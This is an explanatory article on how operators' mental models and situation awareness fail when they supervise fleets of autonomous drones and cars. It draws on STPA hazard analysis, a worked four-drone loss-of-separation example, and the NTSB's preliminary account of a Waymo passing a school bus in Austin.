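# Mental models and operator error in the supervision of multiple autonomous vehicles

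## What is an operator's picture of a fleet, and what must it contain?

Drones, mobile robots, uncrewed boats and driverless cars increasingly work in groups overseen by one person, the operator, who usually sits at a screen some distance away. The vehicles mostly steer themselves. The operator gives them goals, approves or refuses their plans, and steps in when something goes wrong.

An operator supervising a fleet relies on beliefs about each vehicle, such as that a drone is on its way home, that its battery will last, and that nothing is in its way. When one of those beliefs is wrong, a command that seems sensible to the operator can endanger a vehicle. Engineers who analyse hazards in complex systems call these beliefs the controller's "process model" and say the model is inconsistent when it differs from the truth. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use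 the terms "mental models" and "situation awareness". The two sets of terms only partly overlap in meaning.

### Supervisory control and remote driving

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, approves plans and intervenes, while automation does the moment-to-moment driving or flying. The engineer Thomas Sheridan brought the term into use in the 1960s, in work on remotely operated manipulators. A pilot using an autopilot is a familiar case. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023), a conference presentation on human-machine teams, describes the human as setting the goal, supervising and intervening, while the automated controller handles the feedback control of the aircraft. A remote driver, by contrast, also does the feedback control, using a wheel or stick while watching a video feed.

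*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) adopts an earlier scheme that divides drone control into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop handles navigation, including routes to waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop covers the mission and the payload, such as a camera. Checking the vehicle's health spans all three. An operator who has to work in the innermost loop has little attention left for anything else, so anyone managing several aircraft must stay mostly in the outermost loop and leave the rest to automation.

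Authors define "control" and "supervision" differently. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) uses "control" for low-level inputs to flight, navigation and payload, and "supervision" for higher-level commands, such as approving a plan. Porat and colleagues use "supervision" for monitoring a drone's health and status, and "control" for managing its mission and payload. A claim that one person can "control" some number of drones therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these tasks the person is doing.

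A supervisor also has to rely on unconfirmed beliefs for longer than a remote driver does. The driver sees the result of each correction almost at once, but the supervisor may approve a route and not find out for several minutes whether it was a good one.

### Watching a fleet, or answering its calls

In dedicated supervision, an operator continuously watches a fixed set of vehicles. Smith, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, asked ten people with experience of crewed or uncrewed flying to imagine a job in which one operator supervises nine food-delivery drones over San Diego, each flying a preprogrammed route of about twenty minutes. The operator would have the same nine aircraft on the screen from take-off to return.

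Remote assistance for driverless taxis mostly works differently, with a pool of agents serving a large fleet and no agent watching any particular car. When a car meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a road crew waving traffic through a red light, it sends a request. A free agent opens the camera views and answers a question or suggests a path. The car keeps driving itself throughout, and the agent moves on to the next request, which probably comes from a different car on a different street.

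The dedicated operator's picture may be out of date, but it includes earlier events, such as one drone leaving with a weak battery or another having already changed route once. The pooled agent starts with no knowledge of the car's situation and must rely on what the car transmits to learn where it is, which way it faces, what it was trying to do and what stopped it, perhaps while it blocks a lane. Even an agent who knows the vehicles thoroughly can lack this information. The pooled agent is more likely to miss something that happened before the call, while the dedicated operator is more likely to trust something that has since changed.

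Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, compare the supervisor of an uncrewed aircraft with the operator of a nuclear or chemical plant, who struggles to stay vigilant through long quiet periods and then has to intervene suddenly, without the understanding or practice needed. A pooled agent with a steady queue of requests may escape the boredom, but this agent's whole job is sudden intervention.

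Many proposals fall between these two arrangements. In what drone researchers call M:N operation, several operators share a larger number of vehicles and pass them to one another as the workload shifts, so a dedicated supervisor sometimes takes over an unfamiliar vehicle.

### Four drones

In a hypothetical fleet, one operator supervises four delivery drones, A, B, C and D, which carry meals from a base to customers. Software called the fleet controller plans the routes of all four together. The operator approves or denies each proposed plan, and the fleet controller passes approved tasks to the drones. Each drone has its own flight controller, which keeps it on course. The operator's screen shows the proposed plan and the position, battery charge and health of every drone.

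This arrangement follows Johnson and colleagues' general model, which was designed to fit many kinds of multi-drone system. In their model, the operator maintains three models: one of the fleet controller, one of the fleet, and one of the environment and mission. The software also holds models, as stored data. The fleet controller has a record of the fleet and the environment, and so does each flight controller for its own drone. There are thus at least three versions of drone C's position, which can differ: C's own estimate, the fleet controller's latest record, and the operator's belief.

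### Lasting knowledge and current belief

A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. For example, the operator of this fleet knows that the fleet controller sends any drone with a low battery to the nearest landing site. The operator's picture is what they believe now about each vehicle's state, plan and surroundings. It might include the belief that drone B has 30 per cent charge and is heading north, which will soon be false.

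The first idea is usually traced to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. Forty years later Donald Norman applied the idea to machines. People form models of the devices they use, Norman argued, and draw explanations and predictions from them, but the models are incomplete, they fade, and similar devices get mixed up in them. (An operator who moves between two makes of drone has reason to worry about that last point.)

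In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) tried to clarify a term that was widely used but rarely defined. They defined a mental model by its function, as what lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next. Much of the evidence they reviewed is indirect, because researchers infer mental models from what people do rather than observing them. Some experimenters varied the type and form of the knowledge people had, and others tested whether training on one task carried over to another.

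The distinction between the two kinds of belief matters because they go wrong in different ways. An operator can correct a stale belief about drone B's position by glancing at the map. But an operator who is wrong about where the fleet controller sends drones with low batteries can read an accurate map and still expect B to turn the wrong way when its battery runs low.

System-safety engineers use one term for both kinds. In a handbook for STPA, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a process model as the beliefs a controller uses to make decisions. They say a human's process model is usually called a "mental model". This usage is broader than the one in human factors, so an engineer who reports a flawed mental model may mean only that the operator had not noticed a drone turning.

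According to Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, any process model, human or automated, must contain the required relationships among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. For drone B, these might be the relationship between charge, wind and remaining range; the current charge of 30 per cent; and the fact that B can switch from delivering to diverting without a command from the operator. The current value belongs to the operator's picture, and the other two belong to the mental model.

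Leveson also explains why the lasting part is rarely quite right. Designers form their model from ideals and averages before the system exists, and procedures and training come from that model. Operators then adjust what they learned to the actual machine, which has manufacturing variations and changes as it ages. If the manual lists a flight time of 25 minutes but drone A, with its older battery, flies for only 21, a good operator learns this. An operator supervising four nominally identical drones may therefore need four slightly different mental models.

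### Three levels of situation awareness

The nearest human-factors term to the operator's picture is situation awareness, in the sense that Mica Endsley gave it in the 1990s. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation. The operator sees that drone B has 30 per cent charge.
- Level 2 is understanding what they mean. With this headwind, 30 per cent will not get B to the customer and back.
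- Level 3 is projecting what happens next. B will divert within a couple of minutes, and its new path will cross C's.

Level 1 corresponds fairly well to Leveson's current values. The higher levels also draw on the lasting knowledge, since an operator can't get from a battery reading of "30 per cent" to the prediction "B will cross C's path" without knowing how fast the battery drains and how the fleet controller chooses a landing site. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and treats mental models as one way people get round them. For example, an operator who knows how the drones behave can leave three alone for a while and look at the fourth.

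The two schemes match only loosely. Leveson's scheme does not distinguish noticing a number from understanding what it means, which matters a good deal to display designers. Endsley's three levels describe a person's knowledge, but hazard analysts also need to describe what the software has on record. Researchers also dispute how much situation awareness explains. Still, the three levels work well enough as a checklist of what an operator should know about each drone.

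### The loop that keeps a picture current

Suppose the operator approves a new route for drone B. The command goes to the fleet controller, which sends it to B, and B's motors turn it. Onboard sensors measure the new position and remaining charge, a radio link carries the readings back, and the display shows them. The operator reads the display and revises their belief about B, on which the next command depends.

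The operator needs a model because a reading on the screen does not show how to correct a problem. Leveson lists four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Even a thermostat's model includes the current temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a rule about how heating changes the current one. To choose between recalling B and rerouting it, the drone operator has to estimate what each command would do to B in its present state.

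An operator also uses a mental model to estimate what the vehicles are doing between readings. If a drone flies at 15 metres a second and reports its position every ten seconds, its symbol on the map can be up to 150 metres behind it. Commands also take time to arrive, and aircraft take time to respond. Leveson points out that a controller may have to infer these delays because they are not displayed.

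Skill only partly makes up for poor feedback. In Leveson's words, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In a study by Porat and colleagues, five experienced military operators each monitored five simulated drones. At first, they saw the health data of one drone at a time and compared it with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone on average. The researchers then put the data for all five drones on the screen together and marked each value as intact, warning or fault. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. But they were no quicker to notice that a drone had left its planned route, which had taken them about three minutes with the first version. The markings improved operators' beliefs about the drones' health but not about their routes. The same five people used both versions, at least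 a month apart, so practice may account for some of the gain, but it would be odd for practice to help with engine faults and not with routes.

According to Leveson, a person who supervises an automated controller has to keep two process models accurate, one of the process and one of the automation that controls it. The drone operator has to know what B is doing and what the fleet controller is doing about B.

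### What a fleet adds

An operator supervising four drones needs to know each one's position, battery charge and destination, just as they would for a single drone. Their picture of the fleet must also include information that has little or no counterpart when there is only one vehicle.

An operator's picture of a fleet must include the identity of each drone. An operator supervising four drones can't act on a low-battery reading without knowing which drone it belongs to, a problem that doesn't arise with a single drone. The control station in Smith and colleagues' study had two screens. The left one showed battery charge and mission progress, the central one showed the map, and only a callsign linked a drone's entry on the left screen to its symbol on the map. An operator who misread the callsign could match a correct reading to the wrong drone.

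The picture must also include relations between vehicles, such as whether B and C are too close, which the operator can't judge from either vehicle alone. Four drones make six pairs and nine make thirty-six, so this part of the picture grows faster than the fleet. Johnson and colleagues count both too little and too much separation among the hazards of a multi-drone system. Outside events can also affect several vehicles at once. In one of the scenarios that Smith and colleagues presented, a sudden airspace closure affected four of the nine drones within several minutes. The operator could send a drone back to base, reroute it or move its waypoints, and any of these changes may put it in the way of another.

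An operator needs to understand the fleet planner's goals more than those of any single autopilot, because one drone's behaviour may depend on another drone. For example, the planner may slow drone D to let drone A pass. An operator who looks only at D will find no fault and no explanation for the slowdown, and may well override a manoeuvre that was keeping the two aircraft apart.

Finally, the picture must include what other people have done. One participant in Smith and colleagues' study hoped to be able to pass some aircraft to a neighbour "if things get bad", and others also wanted a second operator at hand. A handover relieves one operator but creates a new problem for the one who takes over. Porat and colleagues warn that operators can lose their orientation and situation awareness when they switch between vehicles or missions, as they must during a handover. The person who takes over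 drone C needs to know where it is and what the previous operator told it to do, promised to do or decided to leave alone.

People who share control can also leave a gap that none of them notices, because their pictures of each other's work conflict. Leveson recounts that when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, a surveillance officer believed she was tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the northern area believed she was tracking aircraft in his area too.

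Leveson and Thomas give a procedure for working out what a picture must contain. The analyst identifies a controller's responsibilities, then what the controller must believe to fulfil them, and then what feedback could support those beliefs. In their example, an aircraft's brake control unit must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect that the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs wheel speeds. The same steps for the operator of drones A to D might give the following.

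| Responsibility | What the operator must believe correctly | Feedback that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only plans that are still safe | Which drones the plan moves, where they are now, how old the plan is | Plan with a time stamp, beside live positions |
| Keep the drones apart | Where each pair of routes will cross, and when | Projected paths on one map |
| Get each drone down before its battery runs out | That drone's charge, distance to a landing site, and wind | Remaining range, shown beside the callsign |
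| Step in when the fleet controller errs | What it is trying to achieve and which data it is using | The reason for each proposed change |
| Take over a drone from a colleague | What the colleague has already commanded | A log of commands, with names |

A list of this kind helps in deciding how much information a display should show. Participants in Smith and colleagues' study gave the availability of information the lowest median rating of any feature, 5 on a seven-point scale, and asked for weather, terrain, airspeed, altitude and nearby traffic. One said, "You can't have too much information," but another wanted to take in the whole display at a glance. The researchers showed them prepared slides at an unhurried pace, so nobody had to find a reading while several drones needed attention at once.

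## How does a wrong picture produce an unsafe command?

An operator's false belief about a drone becomes dangerous when it leads the operator to give a command, or fail to give one, while the drones are in a state where that can cause harm. Otherwise, the operator can safely hold the belief for a whole shift. Engineers use STPA to trace the connection between belief and harm backwards, from the harm to the command and then to its causes.

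In US Army-funded research, Johnson and colleagues applied STPA to one operator supervising many drones. In an MIT thesis on the same subject, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (2021), Johnson argues that older hazard analysis techniques cannot handle systems this complex and that none of them can provide recommendations early in development.

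Johnson and colleagues were also wary of relying on simulators. A simulation reveals only what the experimenters set out to test, and they often assume a fixed set-up, few adverse conditions, simplified flight dynamics and reliable automation. An analyst using STPA can start from a description of who controls what, before anyone has built the system.

### From losses to a chain of command

STPA has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders will not accept. For a multi-drone system, Johnson and colleagues suggest a failed mission, a death or permanently disabling injury, and lost or damaged drones or other equipment. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, two drones flying too close together is a hazard, and their collision is a loss. The distinction is useful because engineers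 can try to keep drones apart, even though they can't control the gust that turns a near miss into a crash.

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The one by Johnson and colleagues, on which the four-drone fleet is based, has three main levels:

| Level | Responsibilities | What it has a model of |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | State the aims of the mission; make sure the system's actions stay consistent with them | The fleet controller; the fleet; the environment and mission |
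| Fleet controller | Monitor the operator's inputs, the drones and the mission; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans | The fleet; the environment and mission |
| Flight controller on each drone | Control position and path; run the payload; carry out tasks | Its own drone; the environment and mission |

The fleet controller in this diagram has no model of the operator. It keeps no record of whether the operator has read a plan, is busy with another drone, or has misunderstood the last message, so it will send plans at the same rate whether or not the operator is keeping up. Some automation does have such a model. For example, Leveson and Thomas mention cars with sensors that try to detect an inattentive or intoxicated driver.

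### Three unsafe ways to approve a plan

In the third step, the analyst works out when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. Johnson and colleagues find three ways in which the operator's command to approve a plan can be unsafe.

The operator may withhold approval from a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives. If that plan would have sent drone B to a landing site, B keeps flying until its battery runs out. The operator may also approve a plan that does not meet the objectives, such as one that routes two drones through the same point. Or the operator may approve a plan too late, when it is no longer as good as it was when the fleet controller proposed it. Johnson and colleagues connect all three errors to every hazard on their list of examples, including loss of separation.

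STPA has a fourth category, in which a command lasts too long or stops too soon. It does not apply here because approval is a discrete command, which the operator gives by pressing a button once. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with an aircraft's brakes. If the brakes work only while the controller keeps sending a "brake" command, the controller can stop sending it too soon. If the designer instead uses separate commands to start and stop braking, neither has a meaningful duration, and the same danger falls under another category, as a "stop" command that comes too early.

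Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs in one of them. Their claim does not cover the causes of unsafe commands, which are far more varied.

They also insist that the analyst describe an unsafe command by the true state of the system, not by what the controller believed. For example, the analyst should write "The operator approves the plan when it will bring B too close to C" rather than "The operator approves the plan when wrongly believing that C has gone", because the second entry mixes the command with one possible cause of it.

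The rule leaves room for other causes, which the analyst looks for in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command:

- The controller itself fails physically, as when a computer loses power.
- The way it chooses commands is flawed. For a person, this covers decision-making, which training, procedures and past experience all shape.
- Another controller gives it an unsafe instruction.
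- Its process model is wrong.

Only the last of these involves a wrong picture. An operator who knows exactly where B and C are may still approve a dangerous plan if operators are required to approve every low-battery diversion immediately, and better information about C would not prevent that.

### Three scenarios out of 130

The full analysis by Johnson and colleagues produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for designers to answer. They describe three of the scenarios in detail, and all three concern approval that comes too late.

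**A plan becomes urgent without the operator knowing.** Suppose the fleet controller proposes bringing drone D home early for a battery change. The request can wait ten minutes when it arrives, so the operator deals with two others first. Then the wind picks up, D's remaining range shrinks, and the plan has to start within two minutes. The screen doesn't change, because the designers provided no alert for requests that become urgent after they arrive. No component has failed, but the operator still believes the request can wait, which was true when it arrived, and has no reason to reconsider.

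**The fleet controller revises plans faster than the operator can review them.** If checking a plan for four drones takes 40 seconds and a new version arrives every 30, the operator never finishes checking one. Each revision may well be better than the last because it uses more recent positions, but the operator is stuck in what Johnson and colleagues call a "perpetual cycle" of reviewing. They connect this scenario to late approval and note that a scenario can lead to other unsafe commands too. This one could easily lead to all three, since a frustrated operator might approve a plan after reading half of it or stop approving plans altogether. An operator who has read the first half of one version and the second half of the next may also form a picture that matches neither.

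**An approved plan stops being valid before the drones carry it out.** Johnson and colleagues give five possible reasons:

- The system lets the operator approve plans far in advance.
- Interference or degraded equipment delays the command on its way to the drone.
- The operator cannot change a plan after approving it.
- The fleet controller produced a plan that was never feasible.
- Nothing in the system detects changes that invalidate an approved plan.

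An operator who approves a route at noon for a 12:15 flight may have an accurate picture at the time. If a crane then goes up on the route, the operator's mistake, if any, is to assume that the approved route needed no further checking. When the radio link delays a command, the operator may have approved the plan promptly and correctly. Leveson and Thomas put safe commands that the system executes badly or not at all in a separate category, and the delayed command seems to belong there. Listing it under late approval makes the operator look responsible for a problem in the radio link.

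One of the 64 questions is which controller should check that a command is still appropriate between approval and execution. The control structure does not settle this, because the operator has to make sure that the system's actions stay consistent with the mission, and the fleet controller also has to monitor the mission. Each could reasonably leave the check to the other.

Most of the recommendations, such as an alert when a waiting plan becomes urgent, follow fairly directly from the scenarios. Johnson and colleagues add that designers must repeat the analysis after adopting a recommendation, in case the change creates a new hazard. For example, a busy operator might miss an extra alert.

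### How the belief goes wrong

When the cause is a wrong process model, the analyst still has to explain how it became wrong. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities: the controller receives incorrect information, receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it, does not receive information when needed, or needs information that the system was never designed to provide. Elsewhere in the handbook, they discuss misleading sensors, wrong starting values and changes made by other controllers. Together, these make seven kinds of flaw, shown here with examples from the four drones.

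| What goes wrong | Example | What the operator wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is missing | The display has no warning that a waiting plan has become urgent | The plan can wait |
| Feedback is late | B's position reaches the screen 40 seconds after B measured it | B has not yet reached the river |
| Feedback is false | A faulty sensor reports B's 30 per cent charge as 60 | B can finish its round |
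| Feedback is ambiguous | D's speed reads zero, which fits both a delivery and a blocked path | D is making a delivery |
| The operator misreads or ignores correct feedback | The operator reads C's charge as B's | B has plenty of charge |
| An initial assumption is wrong | After a restart, the display shows A at the base by default | A is on the ground |
| Another controller changes something | A colleague reroutes C shortly before a handover | C is on its original route |

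The boundaries between these kinds are not always clear. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's brake controller does not brake after landing because it treats a wheel speed of zero as a sign that the aircraft has already stopped. Wheel speed can briefly be zero while the anti-skid system is working. They classify this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. But they also list zero wheel speed from locked wheels, on an aircraft that is still moving, as correct but misleading sensor feedback. An analyst who calls such a reading misleading will probably want another sensor, while one who says the controller misread it will want to change the controller. If the controller is a person, that change usually means more training.

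Wrong initial assumptions are easiest to see in software. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground. Leveson and Thomas point out that these values may be wrong when pilots restart the system in the air. Similarly, a remote assistant may open a car's camera views and wrongly assume that the car was driving normally until a moment ago.

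People also update their beliefs from their own commands. Leveson and Thomas warn that someone who orders a machine to do something is likely to assume unconsciously that the machine has done it. The automation may have blocked the command as unsafe, or a fault may have stopped it. Engineers can check software for this mistaken assumption, but it is harder to rule out in a person, and a failure message helps only if the person notices it.

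Operators can be equally unaware of changes made by other controllers. According to Leveson and Thomas, the manufacturers of some aircraft can update the software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. Similarly, a fleet controller's rule for choosing landing sites could change during a drone operator's day off, leaving the operator with an outdated mental model.

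A diagram in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2017) labels a flawed process model "inconsistent, incomplete, or incorrect". An operator who has never learned that a drone can stop by itself has an incomplete model. They do not consider whether C has stopped, so they hold no false belief about it.

### From a stale belief to a loss of separation

Drone B has made a delivery and is hovering over a garden with a low battery. The fleet controller proposes sending it east to a landing site, on a path that crosses drone C's route at a right angle and at the same height. The drones must stay at least 100 metres apart. B is 900 metres from the crossing point and C is 300 metres from it. Both fly at 15 metres a second, so C should pass the crossing point after 20 seconds, and B needs at least 60 to reach it. The plan is safe as long as C keeps moving.

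The operator is dealing with drone D and does not open the plan straight away. Ten seconds after the proposal, C's flight controller stops the drone because a crane has swung across its route. The map shows C standing still, but the operator is looking at D's camera. The plan still shows where C was when the fleet controller made it, and the system does not recheck plans awaiting approval.

| Seconds after the proposal | What is true | What the operator believes |
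|---|---|---|
| 0 | C is 300 m short of the crossing point and moving | C is on its way |
| 10 | C stops, 150 m short | C is still moving |
| 20 | C is still stopped | C is passing the crossing point |
| 30 | C is still stopped; the operator approves the plan and B sets off | C is 150 m past the crossing point |
| 80 | The crane has moved and C sets off again; B is 150 m from the crossing point | C is 900 m past it |
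| 90 | B and C reach the crossing point together | C is more than a kilometre away |

In STPA's terms, the operator approved the plan too late, when it would bring B and C together. The hazard is loss of separation. The immediate cause is the operator's belief that C had already gone. Two flaws from the earlier list explain that belief: the map showed correct feedback but the operator did not look at it, and the system did not warn that the plan had become unsafe. The operator's mental model may also have been incomplete, if it did not include the possibility that C would stop by itself.

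Whether the approval was unsafe depended on its timing. If the operator had approved the plan immediately, B would have passed 150 metres in front of the stationary C. Approval at any time from about 21 to 39 seconds would have brought the drones within 100 metres of each other, ignoring the time they need to pick up speed. After 45 seconds, approval would have been safe again because C would have crossed well ahead of B, even though the operator would have been just as wrong about C. The analyst therefore has to define an unsafe command by the drones' true positions, because neither the length of the delay nor the size of the operator's error is enough to identify one.

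A collision-avoidance system on one of the drones might prevent a crash. Leveson and Thomas would keep the command on the list anyway, because STPA is a worst-case method and a safeguard may not work when it is needed.

### Why the command seemed reasonable

The analysis so far treats the operator much like the brake controller, as something that receives information, updates a model and issues commands. It doesn't explain why a competent person looked at D's camera for half a minute. Several researchers at MIT, where Leveson developed STPA, have tried to add more human psychology to the method.

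Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause to the existing three for human controllers. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, which distinguishes an operator who never saw that C had stopped from one who saw it but thought it unimportant. The other is the inappropriate affordance of action. An affordance is an action that a situation or object seems to invite, such as pulling a handle. A large green "approve" button beside a low-battery warning would be an example of an inappropriate one. Thornberry used the new categories to extend an earlier STPA analysis of a proposed airspace manoeuvre and identified causes that the earlier analysis did not contain.

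Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, proposed another extension, with a refined process model and more attention to organisational influences. This extension separates whether information is available from whether the operator detects it. In the example, the information that C had stopped was available on the map, but the operator did not detect it.

France (2017) argued that none of the earlier additions had become a widely accepted, easy-to-use method, and proposed one called STPA-Engineering for Humans. It grew out of work with General Motors on automated parking, which Green, Vernacchia and colleagues presented at a workshop (*Engineering for Humans*, 2016). The model divides a person's beliefs into those about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. After identifying an unsafe command, the analyst looks for flaws in those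 beliefs, then in how the person updated them, and finally in how the person chose what to do.

The operator of the four drones had flawed beliefs about state (C was moving), behaviour (C would keep flying until commanded otherwise) and the environment (C's route was clear). The operator did not update any of them because D needed attention and the plan looked unchanged. Approving the plan seemed right because B's battery was low and waiting seemed the dangerous choice. France's main aim was to explain in this way why unsafe behaviour can look appropriate to the person at the time.

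France used the method to compare four versions of automated parking with different levels of automation. This use is promising because a designer can see how each version changes what the driver has to know. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, also applied it to the pilots' control of pitch in the Air France 447 accident. As Leveson and Thomas describe the accident, ice blocked an airspeed probe and the autopilot shut off. The flight control system kept working but switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. However, explaining an accident whose outcome is known is an easier test of the method than predicting one. Thornberry's longer list of causes also does not show that the added causes matter in practice.

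### Several controllers, each with a picture

Two commands that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, one operator might send vehicle B north along a street while a colleague sends vehicle C south along it, after each has checked that the street is empty. An analyst who examines one command at a time could miss the conflict.

Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed a version called STPA-Teaming to find such combinations. The analyst looks for gaps, where each controller leaves a task to the other; overlaps, where both act; problems when control passes from one to the other; and mismatches in authority. Two controllers with five possible commands each can produce 25 combinations, and a third controller raises the total to 125. Because the number grows so quickly, Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups cases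 at a more abstract level. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method, STPA-Coordination, to people flying real drones. The researchers, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied a five-day certification course for a system called Valkyrie. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They managed up to three drones, alternating between mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers searched voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings for unsafe commands under nine elements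 of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability.

They found three main problems. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, especially when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes so frequent that trainees missed cues or responded late. Although the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or a battery ran low, trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task.

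The last problem is a gap in the mental model that more position reports would not fill. The confusion about orders is harder to place in the table of seven flaws, because the trainees may have had an accurate picture of the drones but a wrong one of each other. That supports the case for analyzing coordination separately, at least when two people share three drones.

The study is weaker as a test of the method. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting design constraints and training directly improved things such as clarity of authority, but they report neither before-and-after measurements nor how often each problem occurred. One of the two sessions on the day they analysed most closely, 1 February 2024, ended early because of strong gusts. Their observations show that these problems occur with real crews, which an analysis on paper cannot do, but an attentive instructor might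 have noticed the same three problems without the method.

### What the method leaves out

An STPA analysis cannot show whether its list of scenarios is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their own guidance on human and automated controllers "almost surely incomplete" and recommend involving human-factors specialists and people who know how the system operates. Thornberry, who extended STPA, found new causes by starting from an existing analysis, so that analysis must have had gaps.

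Leveson and Thomas also report that, in every comparison with older methods such as fault trees, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more. In some cases, they say, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Finding the cause of a real accident is much better evidence than finding more scenarios, but the claim comes from the method's developers, in a handbook that leaves out most references. Even if true, it would show only that STPA misses less than the alternatives.

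Harel (2026) raises a more basic objection, that STPA still depends on designers identifying most hazardous scenarios in advance, which becomes less realistic as systems grow more complex and spread out. The objection is partly valid for fleets. Designers can foresee that a drone might stop unexpectedly, but they would struggle to foresee the combination that endangered B and C: a crane, a distracting problem with D and an approval within a particular 18 seconds. STPA can still help, because designers do not need to foresee the crane to require that the system recheck every plan before carrying it out.

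The method also deliberately omits frequencies. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, as mechanical failures might, and that the behavior of software and people does not. For people, that seems too strong, since experimenters can measure how often operators miss an alert under given conditions, even if the rate changes when the conditions do. A company that can afford only ten of the 65 recommendations this year needs another way to find out how often its operators face plans that change too quickly.

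## Has this happened in real operations?

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote agent wrongly answered a question about the bus. There was no crash. Few public records show so clearly a remote worker giving false information and a vehicle then moving unsafely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March.

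### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before eight on a clear, dry morning, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

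The stationary Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

So the answer was false, and the movement that followed was unsafe. Several causes would fit these facts, because the NTSB does not explain what the agent saw, when they saw it, or why they answered as they did. It also gives no times for the question, the answer or the departure.

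| Possible reason for the "No" | Did the agent have a false belief about the bus? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera view did not show the lights or stop arms clearly | Yes | The images that reached the agent |
| The images dated from before the signals came on | Yes | Time stamps on the images and the answer |
| Other cars were driving past, so the agent assumed the bus was not loading | Yes | An interview with the agent |
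| The agent misunderstood the question | Perhaps not | An interview with the agent |
| The agent pressed the wrong button | No | A screen recording |

If the agent knew that the stop arms were out and pressed the wrong button, a better camera view would not have helped, and the Austin case would not be an example of a wrong mental model. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed to the error, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either.

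Nothing in the account connects the error with the size of the fleet. Waymo's agents answer one request at a time, and the NTSB does not report how busy this agent was. For now, the Austin incident is best treated as a single-vehicle error that happened in a multi-vehicle operation.

Some news coverage made causal claims that the investigators had not made. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, states that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB does not link the two. A trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined a cause.

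It still had not done so by September 2026, when its account of the case was still marked as preliminary. The agency has also added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. He also warned against trying to determine the root cause before the NTSB does.

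### The same movement without a human error

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the January incident, and Waymo traced the earlier cases to its software. It explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

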